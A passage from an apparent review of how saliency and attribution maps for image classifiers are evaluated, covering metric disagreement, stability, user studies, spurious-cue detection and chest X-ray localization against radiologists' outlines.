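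Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Over all their datasets, they rank SmoothGrad first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM first on the ViT and occlusion first on CLIP. They attribute the difference between the ViT and CLIP to training, reasoning that the two have the same architecture. But their supplement lists a ViT with 16-pixel patches and a CLIP network with 32-pixel patches, so architecture may also contribute.

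The conclusion that rankings vary is safer than any of the rankings. Two of the six metrics are supposed to measure confidence and accuracy separately, but their values are identical throughout the ImageNet results, so every average counts one result twice. If it is counted once, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad tie on ResNet-50 with an average rank of 5.2, and integrated gradients follows at 5.4. Guided backpropagation, whose output barely depends on the class, has the best average on ResNet-50, at 3.8. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet put effectively every image in the same class, and the same two metrics gave every method a score of exactly 0.5.

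### Stability

Grad-CAM was the most stable method in all 12 combinations of dataset and network that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested, but it came tenth out of 11 in the sensitivity test on ResNet-50. The two tests change the image in different ways and measure similarity differently. Sensitivity depends on how far the values move, which does not affect a rank correlation as long as their order stays the same.

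Grad-CAM and integrated gradients differ more than their published component scores suggest, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. On ImageNet, integrated gradients' score of 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21, and Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to 0.93. The 100 highest values overlapped by 6% for integrated gradients and 31% for Grad-CAM.

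Some of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from its coarse grid, which smooths out small changes. The description of the test also doesn't mention rotating the maps back before comparing them. If the image turns by 15 degrees, a correct map should turn with it, but without that step the comparison counts the turn as instability. This penalizes detailed maps more than blurry ones.

Another reason for caution about the overall averages is that the reported shares of images that kept their predicted class are inconsistent. On ImageNet, the share averaged 63% over the five changes, but the highest shares reported for each change on any dataset average only 41%.

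SmoothGrad's poor sensitivity scores are surprising because the method averages away fluctuations. Each map uses fresh random noise, which could account for some of the difference between two maps. But SmoothGrad combined with integrated gradients also uses random noise, and it scored 0.196 on ResNet-50, much better than either method alone.

As with the entropy-regularized maps, stability alone is no evidence that a map is right.

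### How far the metrics agree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) studies the disagreement between metrics. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes and three measure how simple the map is.

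For each method, they checked whether the metrics for one property gave it similar ranks. They counted a case as agreement if the ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. The table gives the share of such cases for images:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 67% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 33% | 11% |
| Grad-CAM | 56% | 44% |
| Expected gradients | 100% | 33% |

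The faithfulness metrics therefore failed to agree on integrated gradients in two thirds of cases. On ResNet-50, where 14 of the methods apply, the ranks that different faithfulness metrics gave to the same method had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with 4.03 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 14. Someone who uses only one or two of these metrics has a good chance of finding a choice that favours a preferred method. Klein and colleagues show that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM.

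Expected gradients performed best overall, with consistent results across the faithfulness metrics. It also performed best in the planted-feature test, which makes the result more convincing because the two studies have little else in common. Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad to other methods, contrary to the findings of Hooker and colleagues.

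### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Attribution methods can give conflicting maps for the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper. Some of these conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things. In the investment example, the second investment has the larger gradient and the first has the larger contribution, so the two rankings differ but both are correct.

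Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, also distinguish between the questions a saliency map can answer. "Why Husky?" calls for all the evidence for a class, while "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" calls only for the evidence that separates two classes. Either question can also concern a broader group, as in "Why Dog?". They argue that existing metrics mostly test answers to the first kind of question, and they propose four new metrics for the others. They apply these metrics to ten methods, four architectures and three datasets.

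An ordinary deletion test can favour different maps depending on whether it measures the class score or the probability. In the earlier example, a lizard's body adds 5 to the scores of two species, and its throat adds 2 to the first species only. Removing the body lowers the first score by 5, while removing the throat lowers it by 2, so a test based on the score favours a map that highlights the body. If these are the only two classes, the probability depends on the difference between their scores. Removing the body lowers both scores equally and leaves the probability at 0.88, while removing the throat lowers it to 0.5, so a test based on the probability favours a map that highlights the throat.

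Differences in the questions being asked can't explain all of the disagreement, though. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both try to show where a layer found evidence for a class, but for some networks only HiResCAM's answer is exact. The eleven faithfulness metrics in LATEC disagree even though they are all supposed to measure the same property. In the hand-built network, integrated gradients passed with one baseline and failed with another that differed by 20 brightness levels out of 255. Changing the baseline formally changes the question, but hardly anyone who chooses a black baseline means to compare the image with black rather than with a very dark grey.

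## Whether the maps help people

In the studies described so far, people mostly judged how good a map looked. Testing whether a map helps someone do something, such as predict the network's answers or catch its mistakes, requires a different kind of experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with online workers when they introduced Grad-CAM.

### Naming the class and picking the better network

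Forty-three workers looked at maps of photographs that each contained objects of exactly two classes, and said which class each map depicted. They were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps, 53.33% of the DeconvNet maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps. Guessing would give 50%, so workers apparently got no usable information about the class from guided backpropagation alone, but they did better when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

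Asking people to name the class from a map is a good test of whether the map is class-discriminative, but not of whether it is faithful to the network. Almost everyone could name the class from a picture of a cat cut out of a photograph, even though the cutout would explain nothing about the network.

Another 54 workers compared two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on images that both had classified correctly. They saw one map from each and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the class but still produced most of the preference, so workers may have been rating how clean the pictures looked. The study used only one pair of networks, so it can't separate the effect of accuracy from anything else that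 makes VGG-16's maps look different. It also doesn't show whether people notice a wrong prediction, since every prediction was right.

The doctor-and-nurse classifier is stronger evidence, because the maps showed its reliance on gender and led to a repair that worked. But the people who read the maps had also invented the method, and nobody tried to find the fault without the maps. The network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, so looking through its mistakes might have revealed the fault.

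### Predicting the network's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured people's understanding of a network more directly. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 online participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some also saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw a map during the test, so the maps could help only if participants learned a rule from them that carried over to new images. A control group saw maps computed from the image alone.

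There were three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves, with a network that relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confuses.

In both animal tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would do badly. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

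| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Input gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |

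Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

Grad-CAM's large lead in the husky task makes sense, because a coarse map is enough to show that a network is using the snow. The leaf scores are too close to rank the methods, since each score is based on only about 30 people. A method's deletion score did not predict how useful it was to people, and if anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful.

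Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show where the network found its evidence but not what it found there. A map can highlight an ear without showing whether its shape, colour or size mattered. They support this with their finding that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike in the fox task than in the others. The explanation is reasonable, but three tasks are too few to establish it. The fox images were also chosen because the network often made mistakes on them, and those mistakes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

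### Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned

People can easily notice a snowy background once a map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people find a flaw when they don't know what to look for. They trained networks on images in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background identified one class. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

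In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings. The TCAV method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

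| Shown with the predictions | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the flawed network's rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people were undecided about a network they should have rejected. Only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it.

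Measurements of the maps suggest why a highlighted tag is hard to interpret. For X-rays of hands with the tag added, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. For the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the flawed network's maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.67 with the ideal. But maps from a sound network, which didn't use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.56. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't safely conclude that the network uses it. The blurred background was even harder to detect than the tag, and none of the methods reliably revealed it.

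The researchers advise using attribution maps to check a suspicion, by explaining the suspected class on images that contain the suspected cue. But someone who already suspects a cue can test it better without a map, by adding the cue to images and seeing whether the network's answer changes. This is how the researchers themselves established that a network was flawed.

### Maps against radiologists' outlines

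In medicine, people often take a map to show where the disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, covering ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to measure how well radiologists do. The main comparison used only findings that the network had correctly detected.

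Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, which included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. But its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the radiologists'. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point a radiologist chose.

The averages hide large differences between findings:

- For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% lower.
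- For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, its brightest point hit the target only 35.7% of the time, although the network detected devices almost perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect).
- For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

The consolidation result probably reflects the difficulty of agreeing on the edges of a diffuse patch more than it reflects Grad-CAM's performance. Grad-CAM's hit rate, which doesn't depend on exact edges, was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding. Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular targets, as expected when a 14 by 14 grid is stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

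Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested whether the attribution methods could locate pneumonia, or a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), any better than a single map that was the same for every patient. They made this map by averaging all the outlines in their training and validation data.

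They also trained the same architecture twice and measured the SSIM between the two networks' maps. The last column shows where the SSIM exceeded 0.5, their minimum for repeatability.

| Method | Pneumothorax, against the fixed map | Pneumonia, against the fixed map | Repeatable after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Worse | Worse | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Worse | Worse | Neither |
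| SmoothGrad | Worse | Worse | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | No clear difference | Worse | Pneumonia only |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No clear difference | Worse | Both |
| XRAI | Better | Better | Both |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of pixels, failed the weight-randomization test on both datasets, though it otherwise looks like the best method. A map that depends mostly on the image will change little when the network is retrained, so XRAI's repeatability may not be a strength. SmoothGrad had poor repeatability, with an SSIM of only 0.176 between its maps from the two pneumothorax networks. On pneumonia, its maps from a randomized network located the disease better than those from the trained one.

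Low repeatability doesn't prove that a method is bad, because two networks may have learned different cues. But a doctor who sees the highlight move after a routine retraining cannot tell whether the network now uses different cues or only the map has changed.

### When the network looked elsewhere

All these comparisons assume that the network should have relied on the area a radiologist would outline. Arun and colleagues point out that it may not have. Chest tubes treat pneumothorax, so a network can detect the condition from the tube, much of which lies outside the outline. A map that highlights the tube would then correctly show the network's flawed reliance on it, but the localization test would count the map as a miss.

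Saporta and colleagues make the same point and conclude that we can't tell whether the network or the method causes poor localization. Support devices are a partial exception. A network that detects them almost perfectly probably uses the devices themselves, so the coarse map is the more likely cause of the poor localization.

The objection justifies using the maps as explanations, but not using them to locate disease. Networks trained on outlines or boxes do that better. Arun and colleagues' outlining network scored 0.404 for pneumothorax, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while XRAI, the best attribution method, scored 0.224.

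If misplaced maps reveal that a network relies on shortcuts, they should accompany wrong predictions, especially at a new hospital, where those shortcuts may stop working. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so a warning sign would have been useful.

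They scored each map by dividing the share of the map that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. Against a chance level of 50%, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps gave a correct report a higher score than a false alarm 48% of the time at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. The network's own confidence distinguished the two better at all three sites, at 65%, 61% and 69%.

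Combining the map with confidence didn't help either. At the original hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. An error detector tuned at the original hospital therefore performed worse in Hanoi with the map than without it.

This is the most direct evidence that a plausible map doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Its main weakness is its crude measure, which counts a highlight on the wrong lung as being on the chest. A radiologist might notice errors that this measure misses. With labels from Stanford to tune the detector, the maps did slightly improve the detection of findings that the networks had missed.

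### Clinicians with the maps in front of them

To isolate a map's effect, a study must give some clinicians the prediction alone and others the prediction with a map. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study of this kind by Sayres and colleagues, in which clinicians graded diabetic retinopathy no better with integrated gradients maps than with the prediction alone. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset the harm.

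Recent studies with clinicians mostly reach the same conclusion, but their designs are weaker. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined maps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Trust ratings don't show whether this distrust was sensible or harmful, since that depends on how good the model is.

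*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which eight doctors had judged a tumour benign and the model correctly called it malignant. Seven of the doctors thought the model's heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. The heatmap may have led them to reject the correct diagnosis, though they might have ignored the model anyway. This is a single case, which the researchers chose as an example of failure.

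Other studies show the map alongside other help. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), clinicians made diagnoses from 154 photographs of the retina, then saw class activation maps together with lists of the five diseases and five lesions the model rated most likely. Any improvement could therefore come entirely from the lists.

How a map is displayed can also matter. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a test with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who were more accurate and more confident when class activation maps used the traditional colours. The survey also reports that participants preferred yes-or-no feedback to heatmaps, because the heatmaps often led to disagreement.
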